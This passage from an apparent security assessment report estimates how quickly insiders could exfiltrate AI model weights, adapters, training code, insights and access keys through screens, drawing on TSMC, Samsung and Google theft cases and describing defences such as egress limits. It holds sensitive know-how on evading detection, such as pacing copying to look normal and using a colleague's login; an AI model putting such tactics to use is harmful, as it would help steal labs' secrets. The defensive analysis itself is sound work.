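Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They found that the compressed weights differed little from the originals and didn't fully test what the model could still do. Small errors in the weights often accompany good performance but don't guarantee it. When the researchers compressed the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.58 bits per parameter and tested it, its MMLU score dropped to 48.4 percent.

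There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a model can be compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter. Li cites research which found that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 0.1 bits, a model that had filled this capacity would lose at least 95 percent of its stored facts, although a thief could teach it the public ones again. Real models may leave much of their capacity unused, so this doesn't rule out 0.1 bits, but the figure looks optimistic for a large model that stores a lot of knowledge.

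Even if the most extreme claim about compression were true, K3 would take up 35 GB, and photographing its weights would take nearly two years, which is impractical. But a thief using machine capture could copy them in about four hours from a programmed display running at 20 Mbit/s.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that a theft goes undetected until it is complete:

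chance of finishing = (1 − p)^T

Here p is the probability that the lab detects the copying on any given day, and T is the number of days the copying takes. If p is 2 percent, the thief has a 98 percent chance of getting through the first day undetected, a 96 percent chance (98 percent of 98 percent) of getting through the first two, and so on. Copying K3 in 7.2 days would succeed 86 percent of the time. Over 144 days, the chance of success falls to 5 percent.

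The table shows how speed, compression and detection combine. The 10 percent column represents a lab that monitors its sessions quite closely.

| Copy | Days needed | Chance at p = 0.1% | Chance at p = 2% | Chance at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB at 1 Mbit/s | 144 | 87% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.4 TB at 1 Mbit/s | 37 | 96% | 47% | 2% |
| 1.56 TB at 20 Mbit/s | 7.2 | 99% | 86% | 47% |
| 0.4 TB at 20 Mbit/s | 1.9 | Over 99% | 96% | 82% |

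For small values of p, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and T. Slowing a thief down by a factor of 20 therefore helps about as much as making the daily chance of detection 20 times higher. A lab that wanted a 95 percent chance of stopping the 7.2-day copy would need a 34 percent chance of detecting it each day. For the compressed copy in the last row, it would need a daily chance of about 80 percent.

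Nobody has measured p for a display leak. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 percent a day, but for a different kind of theft, in which an outside attacker hides weights in a model's answers to fake customers. They exclude physical insiders and expect the attacker to adjust their activity to keep the daily risk low. The 2 percent used here is also hypothetical.

The formula also treats p as fixed, though the researchers acknowledge that faster copying might be easier to detect. This could matter a lot for a remote session, because someone who mostly edits text uses a small fraction of a megabit per second. A session that runs at 20 Mbit/s all night for a week ought to stand out on a graph of network traffic. Copying only during working hours would look more natural, but it would take 22 working days instead of 7.2 days.

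The opposite problem is that detection on one day isn't independent of detection on the next. A monitoring system that misses the copying on Monday because nobody configured it to watch display traffic will also miss it on Tuesday. If there is a 50 percent chance that a lab's monitoring doesn't cover the display at all, and a 50 percent chance that it catches a leak with a probability of 4 percent a day, the average is 2 percent a day. Yet a thief who copies for 144 days has about a 50 percent chance of finishing, ten times what the formula gives. The lab could find out which situation it is in by running a test leak.

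The formula assumes that a theft fails completely if the lab interrupts it. That is plausible for a large model, because half of the weights are worth far less than half as much as the full set. But a thief may be able to resume later from another account, so the lab has to disconnect the session and find out what it was doing.

### Adapters and other small weight files

Some valuable weight files are small. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves, for example by making it better at a particular kind of programming. To change a large grid of weights, engineers train two thin grids and add their product to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, whose thin grids are 32 numbers wide, changes it with only 32 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 262,000, weights.

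An adapter that covers a little over 200 grids of that size has about 56 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 112 MB, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of K3. The table compares the adapter with some small models and a 27-billion-parameter one.

| File, at 16 bits per parameter | Size | Photographed (reference case) | At 1 Mbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 56 million parameters | 112 MB | 52 hours | 15 minutes | 45 seconds |
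| Model, 0.3 billion parameters | 600 MB | 12 days | 80 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Model, 1 billion parameters | 2 GB | 39 days | 4.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| Model, 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 2.9 years | 5 days | 6 hours |

Files like these exist in practice. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that makes the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B a better coding agent, and reports strong benchmark results for it. It also describes Antares, a cybersecurity model from Cisco with versions of 1 billion and 0.3 billion parameters. Their makers published all of these, but a lab could easily have private equivalents.

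Fifty-two hours of photography is about six and a half working days, which a determined person at home could manage, but the work would be unpleasant and have a high chance of failure. The person would need about 37,000 legible photographs, containing some 150 million characters. If software misread one character in 10,000, the copy would have 15,000 errors, and nobody could correct them from context as they could with English text. A few of them might change a weight by many orders of magnitude. Someone who could run programs in the session would find programmed display much easier.

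A stolen adapter is nearly useless without the model it modifies. If that model is public, as Qwen3.6-27B is, the thief can download it and reconstruct the lab's private version in full. Assessors should therefore pay particular attention to private adapters for open models, which may look unimportant because their files are small.

Additional training can also produce a much larger file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 after substantially more training, and the company released it as another full set of 2.8 trillion parameters. A lab's improvements may fit in 112 MB or fill more than a terabyte, depending on how its engineers train and save them.

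Monitoring that has some chance of catching a thief each day offers little protection when the copying takes 45 seconds. The lab might find the leak in its logs afterwards, but the thief would already have the whole file. To protect small weight files, the lab has to decide in advance which sessions can open them.

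## Judging how much code, settings and research findings can be copied

The settings for a training run might fit in a configuration file of about 200 lines. In the reference case, where each screen shows 50 lines and someone photographs a new screen every 5 seconds, copying the file takes 4 photographs and 20 seconds. Copying 50,000 lines of code takes 1,000 photographs and 83 minutes, and copying a million lines takes about 28 hours. Photographing a large model's weights would take decades, so screen-only access protects code and settings far less than it protects weights.

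Real training codebases fall within this range. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) defines a training codebase as a collection of scripts and tools centered on the main training loop. *TorchTitan* (2024), which introduces a deliberately compact codebase of the same name, counts the lines in three public codebases: 9,000 in TorchTitan, 194,000 in DeepSpeed and 269,000 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Only 93,000 of Megatron-LM's lines were core code.

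| Material | Lines | Screens | Photographed every 5 seconds | Filmed at a page a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training configuration (hypothetical) | 200 | 4 | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| TorchTitan | 9,000 | 180 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Custom training pipeline (hypothetical) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 83 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Megatron-LM, core code | 93,000 | 1,860 | 2.6 hours | 31 minutes |
| DeepSpeed | 194,000 | 3,880 | 5.4 hours | 65 minutes |
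| Megatron-LM, all code | 269,000 | 5,380 | 7.5 hours | 90 minutes |
| Very large codebase (hypothetical) | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 28 hours | 5.6 hours |

These times assume that every screen is full. If the average file had 120 lines, it would need three screens, the last one mostly empty, and the total time would rise by a quarter. But someone could spread the work out, photographing all of Megatron-LM in 20 minutes a day over a month of working days, and the network traffic would look like that of an engineer reading code. The lab would be more likely to notice that the person had opened thousands of files unrelated to their job.

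A thief may not need to copy most of a lab's code. The language-model project OpenGPT-X switched to Megatron-LM, which is public, partway through, and *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* reports that this cut the time per training step by 75 percent. If a lab also builds on public code, a thief can download the public part and photograph only the lab's changes. *AXLearn* (2025) estimates that adding one technique to the public codebase TorchTitan takes about 240 lines, or five photographs, though the number varies greatly between models.

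Copying by hand is practical for settings but not for whole codebases. At an average of 30 characters a line, an expert typist could retype the 200-line configuration in about 10 minutes, but would need about 42 hours for 50,000 lines. A phone recording a programmed display at 1 Mbit/s could capture 50,000 full lines in about half a minute.

### Turning pictures back into code

Photographed code has to be converted back into text before a computer can use it. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now do most of this conversion. They identify characters partly by shape and partly by predicting what usually comes next.

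*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models transcribe clean images of code. A word counted as wrong if any character in it was wrong. Kimi-K2.6 got 99.0 percent of words right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 96.3 percent and GPT-5.4 mini got 95.4 percent. GPT-5.4 mini got 96.8 percent when it copied the same pages from text, so most of its errors probably had little to do with reading images.

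At five words a line, a 50,000-line codebase contains 250,000 words. At their respective accuracy rates, Kimi-K2.6 would get about 2,500 of them wrong, and GPT-5.4 mini would get 11,500 wrong.

Many of these errors are small. *Seeing Is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could exactly transcribe 100 recent Python programs from images. Even at full resolution, most models made some mistakes, such as confusing similar-looking characters or leaving out punctuation. When the researchers compressed the images eightfold, weaker models began to invent whole blocks of code, while the Gemini 3 models rarely did.

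Code with small errors can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues had models fix real software bugs while seeing the code only as images. Misquoting the line to be changed caused 37.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits to fail, up from 0.8 percent when it read the code as text. But the models could try again, and the share of bugs they fixed fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and not at all for Kimi-K2.6. A thief would have a harder time, because the models were editing intact files and could test their changes, while the thief would have only the flawed transcript.

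Models make few extra errors when they read text from a photograph of a screen instead of a scan. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) displayed 1,355 document pages on monitors, laptops, tablets and phones and photographed them with ordinary phones. Such photographs often show moiré, a rippled pattern caused by the screen's grid of pixels interfering with the camera's. Among the models with detailed results, the five best got between 4.5 and 8.4 percent of the text wrong. The most accurate of them got 3.6 percent wrong on scanned paper copies of the same pages, about one percentage point less than on the photographs.

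The researchers retook any unreadable photographs, which a thief in a hurry might not be able to do. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes a harder test that mixes photographs of screens with photographs of crumpled and badly lit paper. Even the best models get about 12 percent of the text wrong on this test, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). All these photographs show documents, so the error rate for code could be higher or lower.

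Xiaomi's own model has the best published score on Cui and colleagues' screen photographs. It has only 0.8 billion parameters and uses a separate program to find the blocks of text. A model that small can run on an ordinary laptop, so a thief wouldn't have to upload stolen pictures to an AI company that might notice them.

Video of someone scrolling through code shows each line in many frames, which gives software several chances to read it. But the software also has to join the frames without losing or repeating lines. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an attempt at this with conventional text recognition on three 20-minute screen recordings. Accuracy ranged from 17 to 46 percent at first, and an improved version scored 61, 77 and 14 percent. The recordings showed web browsing, which jumps around more than a code editor with numbered lines. Newer models would probably do much better,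 but these results are a reason not to assume that every filmed page becomes usable text.

Mistakes that look correct are the hardest to find. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025) describes a model reading the partly hidden word "BASE" as "BASELINE". Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts for *Reading or Guessing?* (2026). All five vision-language models they tested strayed further from what was on the page than traditional text-recognition software did.

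If the same thing happens with code, a model might change an unusual setting into a common one, for example by writing a learning rate of 0.0003 when the screen showed 0.00037. The program would still run, so nothing would alert the thief to the error. A lab's unusual choices are often the ones worth stealing, so this could matter more than you'd expect from the overall error rate. But a person can check 200 lines of settings against four photographs in a few minutes, though they couldn't do that for 50,000 lines. The best models available at the end of 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than those in these tests, most of which are smaller or older.

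### Findings that fit in a sentence

Some algorithmic insights are so short that a thief doesn't need a camera. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three categories:

- Training insights cover everything up to the end of the main training run, such as a better model architecture or a new way of cleaning data.
- Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost.
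- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run, or help it give better answers.

The researchers don't count weights, raw datasets or knowledge that is already public.

Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect. Its size determines whether one person can memorise it. Access, meaning how many staff need it for their work, determines how many screens it appears on. Its medium could be source code, a slideshow or only a researcher's memory, and screen controls can't protect what people already know. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. If a rival can work out a technique by using the lab's public model, screen controls do little to protect it.

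RAND's researchers see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Workshop participants said this mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some insights. Model weights are far too large to send through channels this slow.

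An important research idea can be very short. For example, the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, fits in one sentence: "Have people pick the better of two answers, train a model to predict their picks, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot." That sentence has 128 characters, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 12 billion times as much space. An expert could type it in 13 seconds, and most people could remember the gist after reading it once.

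The sentence leaves out a lot, including how many comparisons to collect and how to stop the chatbot from exploiting flaws in the model that predicts people's choices. A thief would still have to work these out, but would know that the approach was worth the effort. The workshop's organisers also counted knowing what does not work as part of an insight, so a table of failed experiments can be valuable too.

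RAND based these conclusions on a literature search, a workshop of 20 experts in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each kind of attacker could use each method of theft, and the researchers combined the answers into five-point scores. A high score therefore means the experts agreed that a method was feasible. It doesn't measure how often the method is used or how much it yields.

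Most of the participants were security specialists, and RAND lists only one under AI research. The group was therefore well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but had much less expertise on which secrets matter most. RAND also didn't try to measure the damage from losing any particular insight. The claim about value and ease of defence is an informed opinion supported by good examples, rather than a calculated correlation. Still, a few examples like the transformer are enough to show that a small file or a short document may need strong protection.

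### Passwords and access keys on screen

A password or access key is valuable because of what it opens, so an assessor should treat it separately from code and findings. Suppose a 40-character key of random letters and digits, about 240 bits, gives access to the storage system that holds a lab's weights. Someone could photograph it instantly or retype it in under half a minute. If the key works from outside the lab, the thief could then download Kimi K3's 1.56 TB in about three and a half hours over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Copying the weights through programmed display at 10 Mbit/s would take about two weeks.

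Any estimate of how long a theft through the display would take therefore holds only if no such key appears on screen, or if the key is useless elsewhere. A key that expires within an hour or works only from inside the protected network is much less dangerous.

A key is usually more useful to an intruder watching an honest researcher's screen than to the researcher, who already has that access. A dishonest researcher gains something new only if the key belongs to someone else or gives more access than their own account does.

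Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that keys and passwords are spread widely across AI development systems. The experts considered theft using exposed credentials feasible even for amateurs. The researchers also cite a figure from RAND's earlier report that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected secret. An AI lab may be more careful than the average GitHub user, and it can check by searching its own code.

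Transcription errors provide little protection against copying. When Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on words containing digits, web addresses or email addresses, accuracy ranged from 92.5 to 100 percent. Many mistakes were in long runs of digits, where models miscounted zeros or swapped characters. One wrong character makes a key useless, but a thief who has the photograph can transcribe the key again.

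### What a thief needs besides the secret

A lab hasn't necessarily lost every secret small enough to leave through a screen. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering skill to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a thief without those resources could sell the method to someone who has them.

They use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much good methods can achieve. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. But the example also shows that a developer needs much more than good methods. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well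 over $500 million. Few thieves could use an insight that needs resources on that scale.

This argument is much weaker for post-training and inference insights. RAND's researchers warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use these insights to improve public models without paying for a full training run. Someone who stole a better fine-tuning method could apply it to an existing open model, and many of those are already very capable.

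Large systems are also hard to rebuild from fragments. RAND's researchers expect a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines to be harder to steal than a short idea. A thief who has 900 of its 1,000 screens of code may be missing a file that everything else depends on, and the pipeline may also rely on the lab's own hardware and internal services. Still, thieves have taken complex manufacturing secrets from the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung, and a rival with skilled engineers could learn a lot from an incomplete copy. It may want only the few hundred lines that differ from public code.

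Findings also go out of date. RAND cites research that found the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret technique that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of normal progress. Its value falls further if rivals discover it independently or something better replaces it, and some insights give an advantage for only weeks.

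Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reply that a good method can outlast any single model. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve each new model the thief trains. Someone who had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have used it on generation after generation of models. This argument is strong for fundamental techniques, but it doesn't apply to every setting in a configuration file, because the best learning rate for one model may be wrong for the next.

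An assessor can ask who could use each insight, how soon, and how long their advantage would last. A cheap post-training method that works on open models deserves strict protection even if it fits on one screen, because many people could use it the same day. A technique that helps only on a cluster of 100,000 chips would interest far fewer thieves, but they would be the lab's most capable rivals.

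## Checking the estimates against real thefts by photograph and by hand

Two recent criminal cases can be used to check these estimates. In Taiwan, a former engineer at the chipmaker TSMC photographed secret documents on his old colleagues' laptops. In South Korea, a Samsung researcher copied the recipe for a memory chip into a notebook. Neither happened at an AI lab, but in both cases insiders gave away small, valuable technical secrets in a way that file-transfer controls can't block.

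### Photographing TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC for eight years, then joined the marketing department of the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines for etching patterns into silicon. He wanted files describing TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its latest way of making chips at the time. According to prosecutors, he hoped to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for its 2-nanometre production line.

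TSMC already had substantial controls. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, by a Taiwanese law lecturer (章, 2026), summarises press reports about them. Staff could open a file only if their rank and work required it. The system recorded who opened what, when, from where, on which device and for how long. It alerted security staff to unusual behaviour, such as clicking through pages in a regular pattern. An engineer with permission to open a file could still let someone else look at it. It isn't clear whether the laptops also blocked file transfers, so this may not have been fully screen-only access.

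The most reliable account of the copying is the court's summary of the facts, reported by the news site Domino Theory. In August 2023, Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen did much the same at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who opened a file remotely on his laptop.

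Chen Li-ming's third source was Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC engineer. Chen Wei-chieh had no permission to use the relevant database, so he logged in with the password of a colleague who knew nothing about the scheme. He photographed files and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), this went on from May 2024 to June 2025.

The court's summary doesn't make clear how many photographs they took. Press reports that 章 cites give more than 400, while an early TechNode report said over 700. The figures may not cover the same period, because the reports giving the lower figure say Chen Li-ming took those pictures while he still worked at TSMC. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) counts more than ten documents rather than photographs. Either figure could fit that count, since ten documents of 40 pages each would take 400 photographs.

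Reports also differ on where it happened. Early ones described a Starbucks near TSMC's offices, but the court's summary places the two meetings at headquarters and in a private home. There may have been other meetings, so the early reports aren't necessarily wrong.

TSMC discovered the theft itself. According to the Taipei Times, it detected irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors carried out searches later that month. According to the press reports that 章 cites, the system raised an alert because someone was clicking through pages with unusual regularity, and the café's security cameras then showed Chen photographing the screen page by page. 章 warns that TSMC has kept its detection methods secret, so outsiders can't confirm this. If the reports are right, TSMC noticed the pattern of page requests, which a lab can log even though it can't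 log photographs taken with a phone.

Chen Wei-chieh's thefts seem to have come to light differently. Prosecutors were checking whether Tokyo Electron had tried to prevent the crime when they found more TSMC secrets on the company's cloud drive. Chen Li-ming then helped them identify the source. By then, Chen Wei-chieh had been taking photographs for about 13 months. Because he used a colleague's account, TSMC's logs would at first have pointed to the colleague, as would an on-screen watermark tied to the account.

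The logs were still useful as evidence. The court ruling that kept both men in custody (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026) lists account records, monitoring-system records and images of the photographed secrets among the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh. It also describes how Chen Li-ming deleted chat messages and how Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work laptop once he knew about the investigation, but neither man could delete the records on TSMC's servers.

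In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 14, according to Bernama's *Taiwan Court Hands Prison Terms In Landmark TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Chen Wei-chieh received six years, partly because his material concerned the chip generation after 2-nanometre. Wu received three years and Ko two, and the court said Ko had helped considerably to establish the facts. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports.

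The court also fined the recipient, Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the public treasury (吳, 2026, *快訊／台積電4內鬼最終局！主謀陳力銘判囚10年...陳韋傑關6年*). Prosecutors had argued that the company had general rules and warnings against this kind of theft, but that there was no evidence of specific measures to prevent it.

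### Copying Samsung's memory-chip recipe by hand

The Samsung document was a Process Recipe Plan for DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers. It listed about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and the settings, such as temperature and pressure, for each. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won ($1.08 billion) developing the technology.

Prosecutors refer to the researcher who copied it as A. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that A expected Samsung to notice anyone copying files or taking photographs. A therefore wrote out the steps line by line in a Samsung-issued notebook, which was less likely to make the security department suspicious. A later gave the notebook to a former Samsung executive, then head of development at the Chinese memory maker CXMT. It isn't clear whether A copied from a screen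 or from paper, but the writing would have taken about as long either way.

The theft went undetected for years. Samsung's technology began reaching CXMT in 2016, but South Korean prosecutors opened their investigation only in January 2024, when CXMT was already mass-producing chips with the process. Investigators found a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's. Copying by hand had avoided a digital trail, but handwriting analysis of the notes led investigators to A.

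No court had convicted A when prosecutors announced charges against ten other people in December 2025. A had been in China for nearly ten years and was the subject of an Interpol notice. The seven-year sentence in April 2026 went to another former Samsung employee, 56-year-old Jeon. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* links Jeon to handwritten notes, but since A was abroad, it probably wasn't Jeon who copied the recipe. Jeon had received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) and stock options from CXMT. Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* reports that Kim, a former Samsung department head, received a separate seven-year sentence for his part in the original leak.

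TechSpot reports that Jeon testified in a Seoul court in August 2026 that CXMT had lacked basic laboratory facilities when it started, had never planned to do its own research, and had executives who wanted Samsung's recipe from the beginning. Jeon may have had reasons to shift the blame to his former employers, but his testimony fits the prosecutors' account. It suggests that CXMT decided what it needed before anyone opened the notebook, so A didn't have to guess which of Samsung's many documents was worth hours of copying.

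The recipe alone wasn't enough to make the chips. CXMT also hired a group of former Samsung engineers, who tested and adapted the process. Prosecutors say it obtained technology from another South Korean chipmaker, SK hynix, through a subcontractor. Even with this help, CXMT took about seven years to reach mass production.

Handwritten notes are particularly hard for employers to control because people also make them for legitimate reasons. According to press reports that 章 discusses, Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president at TSMC, took dozens of boxes of his own notes about the 2-nanometre process when he retired in July 2025. He then joined Intel. TSMC has sued him, and prosecutors were still investigating when Domino Theory reported on the case in April 2026. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether the notes contained trade secrets and whether he was entitled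 to keep them.

Taiwan's courts treat writing out evidence by hand as a form of copying when they protect it. In a separate TSMC case, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026) allowed a defendant and his lawyer to examine secret material only on the court's premises and equipment, and barred them from photographing it or copying it by hand.

### Theft at AI companies

There is no well-known court case about someone photographing or retyping screens at a leading AI lab. The nearest conviction involved a different method of theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models.

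According to US prosecutors, Ding copied material from Google's files on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal cloud account. He took thousands of pages over about a year, starting in May 2022. Google found the uploads in its network logs only after it learned at the end of 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

Ding didn't need a camera because he had a laptop that could copy text and reach the internet. Screen-only access would have blocked that route, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped him. He would have had to photograph the pages by hand, but at one every 5 seconds, 2,000 pages take less than three hours.

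The case also shows a risk of relying on logs. Google had a record of the uploads, but it was of little use until someone had a reason to look at it. A lab that logs which files each researcher opens could easily have the same problem.

### How the amounts compare with the estimates

The chip thefts involved so little information that capture speed hardly mattered. The table below applies the earlier estimates of one photograph every 5 seconds and 20 handwritten words a minute. For illustration, it assumes that each of Samsung's 600 steps took up one line of 40 characters.

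| Material | Amount | Estimated capture time |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's recipe, photographed | 12 screens | 1 minute |
| Samsung's recipe, copied by hand | 24,000 characters | 4 hours |
| TSMC's files, lower press count | 400 photographs | 33 minutes |
| TSMC's files, higher press count | 700 photographs | 58 minutes |
| Custom training pipeline (hypothetical) | 1,000 photographs | 83 minutes |
| Adapter of 112 MB | 37,000 photographs | 52 hours |
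| Kimi K3's weights | 520 million photographs | 82 years |

Even the higher TSMC figure amounts to about an hour of photography in a scheme that lasted almost two years. The same number of photographs could capture 35,000 full lines of code, nearly four times as much code as all of TorchTitan. The comparison is rough because chip documents contain diagrams and charts as well as text, but it supports the estimate that a patient insider could photograph a medium-sized training codebase.

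The Samsung recipe is about three times as long as the 200-line training configuration in the earlier example. On these assumptions, A chose a method 240 times slower than photography because it seemed less likely to attract attention. A ban on phones would not have stopped A. For an asset this small, an assessor who considers only the fastest method could miss the one a thief would use.

Neither case suggests that photographing or hand-copying model weights is practical. Copying even the adapter would take more than 50 times as many photographs as the highest count in the TSMC case.

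The earlier formula for the chance of finishing a theft unnoticed counts days of continuous copying. The TSMC case suggests counting sessions instead when the asset is small, because thieves copy small assets in short bursts. Some of the press reports describe logins of about three minutes each. At one photograph every 5 seconds, 400 photographs would take 12 such logins. As a hypothetical example, if TSMC had a 2 percent chance of noticing each login, the thief would have a 78 percent chance of finishing undetected. If TSMC's chance were 10 percent, the thief's would fall to 28 percent. Repeated logins are therefore risky even when each one is brief, while a thief who needs only a single page takes that risk once.

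### Why known cases are a biased sample

These cases come from court records and news reports, so they include only thefts that someone detected and pursued. A researcher who photographed a single page and quietly used the idea in a new job would probably never appear in these sources.

The bias could be large. Suppose 100 people take ten photographs each, another 100 take 700 each, and employers catch 10 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Ninety of the 100 known cases would involve 700 photographs, although half the thieves took only ten. An assessor who relied on the known cases would overestimate both the size of a typical theft and the chance of catching the thief.

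How these thefts came to light is further evidence of the problem. The victim's own monitoring seems to have caught people while they were still taking photographs in only one case, the first TSMC scheme. Investigators found Chen Wei-chieh through the recipient's cloud drive, and the Samsung recipe had been in use for years before anyone was charged. In another case, prosecutors accuse a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged Chinese military-linked spy network. Some of these thefts might have stayed secret if investigators had not been looking into something else.

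Even a theft the victim knows about may not lead to a conviction. A fourth TSMC employee, Liao, also showed Chen Li-ming secret material. Prosecutors closed his case because he hadn't intended anyone to use the secrets abroad and TSMC hadn't filed a complaint against him. 章 thinks TSMC probably spared him because he had cooperated. An AI lab could have similar reasons to settle a case privately, and might also want to avoid explaining its secrets in court.

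A DRAM recipe also has far fewer possible buyers than a cheap method for improving an open model, because it is useful only to a company that can build a factory. Investigators could compare CXMT's documents with Samsung's line by line, but a rival lab that stole an algorithmic insight could write its own code and leave nothing to match. It could also plausibly claim to have discovered the insight independently, since independent discovery is common in AI research. Thefts of AI insights through a screen may therefore be harder to detect than the chip thefts, so the lack of well-known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

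## Reducing what can be captured from a screen

Samsung's researcher A wrote out the recipe by hand because a camera seemed too risky. Closing a fast route pushes a thief onto a slower one, which helps only if the slower route takes too long for the asset. Without programmed display, a thief would need 82 years to photograph Kimi K3's weights, but even without a camera as well, they could retype a 200-line configuration in about 10 minutes. An assessor should therefore begin with the technical controls that protect large files, because most researchers will hardly notice them, and then ask how much intrusion into people's working lives is justified to protect small secrets.

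### Keeping weights out of research sessions

A lab can close all five capture routes for weights at once by blocking research accounts from accessing weight files in its storage system. Researchers can still use the model through a service that runs under its own account. For example, a researcher might submit 1,000 test questions, and the service would load the weights, run the model and return the answers.

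Anthropic planned in October 2024 to include research tools without direct access to weights in its security measures, according to its log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who needed the weights themselves would get temporary access after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve requests for weights and that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

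These measures make a single stolen account much less useful, but an engineer with an approved reason can still read the weights. Anthropic's report excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of its current protections, and defines them broadly as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An assessor should count how many people at a lab fit that definition, because the control doesn't protect much if most of the research staff do.

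The service itself can also leak weights. If a tool displays any 1,000 weights on request, perhaps for research into how the model works, a user could slowly use it to read all of them unless the lab limits how many it returns in total.

Forgotten copies of a model can undo all of these measures. Engineers save intermediate versions during training, make compressed versions for testing, and may leave both in shared folders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to get around access controls. An assessor can log in with an ordinary research account and search for every large file the account can open, setting the size threshold well below 112 MB so that the search also finds adapters. Anthropic's 2024 plans included planting fake weight files. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so an alert that someone has done so is unlikely to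 be a false alarm.

### Capping and monitoring bandwidth

Some researchers do need to read weights, so the lab has to limit how fast data can leave their sessions. In May 2025, Anthropic announced what it called preliminary egress limits on traffic leaving the computing environments that hold its weights. The weights are so large that stealing them requires moving an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being caught, even after breaking into much of its network. It also reported that introducing the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to understand what data was leaving its systems.

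Anthropic still lists egress limits among its controls. In its February 2026 report, it says the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, notes that the limits are among the ten controls listed there. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap.

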